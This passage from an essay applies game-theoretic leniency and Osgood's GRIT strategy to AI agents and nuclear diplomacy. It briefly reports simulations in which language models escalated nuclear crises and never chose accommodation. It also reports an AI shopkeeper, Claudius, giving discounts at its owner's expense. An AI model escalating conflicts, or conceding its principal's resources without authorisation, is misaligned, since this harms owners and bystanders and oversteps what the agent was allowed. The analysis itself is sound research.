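Inspection would also reveal how lenient an agent is. If an AI system announced that it would retaliate but intended to let most defections pass, others would find out, and the number of exploiters would rise as it did for Ann.

Current language models don't seem to concede readily when the stakes are high. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises in which no model ever chose any of the accommodating moves available. When models de-escalated, they only became less aggressive. They often threatened to use nuclear weapons but rarely chose all-out nuclear war. But in two games, GPT-5.2 chose a severe move short of all-out war, and a random escalation built into the simulation turned that move into all-out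 war. This is the kind of risk that r stands for in Ann's calculation. A simulation can't show how a model would behave with real weapons, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that nobody can verify that an advanced model won't escalate catastrophically.

### Small concessions that don't wait for a reply

Leniency can prevent a conflict from starting, but two sides that are already hostile need a way to reduce tension. During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) describes how one side announces a more peaceful policy and makes a concession large enough for the other to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It invites the other side to respond without demanding anything specific.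 If the rival doesn't respond, the first side keeps making small concessions, because a suspicious rival may need to see several before it believes they are sincere. If the rival reciprocates, the concessions grow. If the rival acts with hostility, the first side responds in a measured way that shows it isn't weak but leaves room for further progress.

GRIT, unlike tit for tat, keeps offering cooperation to a partner who hasn't returned it. But it keeps its concessions small until the partner responds, and it answers hostile moves, which ALLC doesn't do.

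Bunn gives two examples. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons until the two sides could agree on a treaty. The Soviet Union paused its own tests, and the two governments completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty within about six weeks. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American tactical nuclear weapons from abroad, and the Soviet Union made similarly sweeping cuts. These cases show that GRIT can work, but not how often it does, and the conditions were favourable in both. When Kennedy spoke, the Cuban missile crisis was over and his team had already consulted the Soviets informally. In 1991, the Soviet Union was close to collapse.

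Statistical evidence from the 1980s is less encouraging. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, used monthly records of American and Soviet actions from 1948 to 1989. Soviet behaviour became more cooperative when Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, but his arms-control initiatives had no further detectable effect. Each side continued to reciprocate the other's behaviour, much as in tit for tat. However, this test measured whether Soviet behaviour towards the United States improved, not whether Soviet concessions made the Americans more cooperative. Schneider and colleagues also acknowledge that their data may underweight tacit bargaining.

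In a laboratory experiment reported in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against programmed strategies. A GRIT strategy that stated its intentions, announced its moves and sometimes retaliated against exploitation produced more cooperation than a deceitful competitive strategy, a strategy that cooperated half the time, or tit for tat. The difference disappeared near the end, when all four programs cooperated steadily without announcements. Since the tit-for-tat program couldn't send messages, GRIT's advantage may have come more from communication than from concessions.

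### Limiting what leniency costs

The main objection to leniency is that it attracts exploiters, as Ann's example shows. She can reduce the problem with something like Osgood's measured response. Suppose a mild penalty carries a 1% risk of conflict instead of 5% and keeps the number of exploiters at one. Even if the penalty recovers none of the 2 points Ben took, Ann's expected loss is 3, less than under either of her original policies. This works only if the mild penalty deters people and Ben can recognise it as mild.

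Ann could also retaliate only some of the time. If responding to one suspected defection in five were enough to keep the number of exploiters at one, she would lose 2.6 points a year on average. But if the number of exploiters instead falls steadily from three to one as she retaliates more often, retaliating half the time leaves her with two exploiters and an expected loss of 7 points a year, which is worse than always retaliating or never retaliating.

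Another objection is that small losses add up. After 50 years of ignoring one defection a year, Ann has lost 100 points, as many as she would have lost in the conflict. But if she had retaliated every time, the chance of at least one conflict would have been about 92%. The losses are more worrying if exploiters use their gains to become stronger, because Ann would then face a more dangerous conflict later. She can prevent this by limiting her total losses, provided that when she reaches the limit she does something safer than retaliating, such as ceasing to deal with that partner. However, exploiters who know the limit can take everything below it, and if the limit applies to each partner separately, many exploiters together can still take a lot.

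An agent may also give away what belongs to someone else. When Claudius gave discounts to anyone who asked, Anthropic bore the losses. A negotiating agent that accepts a bad deal to avoid a dispute leaves its owner worse off, and the owner may never have agreed to that. The owner should therefore decide how much the agent can give up and when it has to ask first. Clifton and colleagues suggest a manual to help human overseers judge how their AI systems reason about commitments. Such a manual could include these limits. Retaliation isn't always better, however, because a conflict can also harm the owner and people who had no part in the dispute.

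The simplest safeguard is to be lenient only where conflict would do the most harm. A shop that refuses a dishonest customer risks only an argument, so it has little reason to tolerate cheating. A state that suspects a nuclear rival of a minor treaty violation has much more reason to be lenient. If there were three times as many exploiters and Ann's other numbers stayed the same, leniency would be worthwhile only if the conflict would mean a loss of more than 120 points.

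Such a rule gives partners a reason to make conflict look more dangerous. If Ben knows that Ann concedes whenever the possible damage is large enough, he can threaten greater damage to make her concede. Ann can partly avoid this by counting only dangers that would exist without his threat, such as the risk that a false alarm sets off weapons both sides already have. She would still have to work out which dangers Ben had created to influence her.
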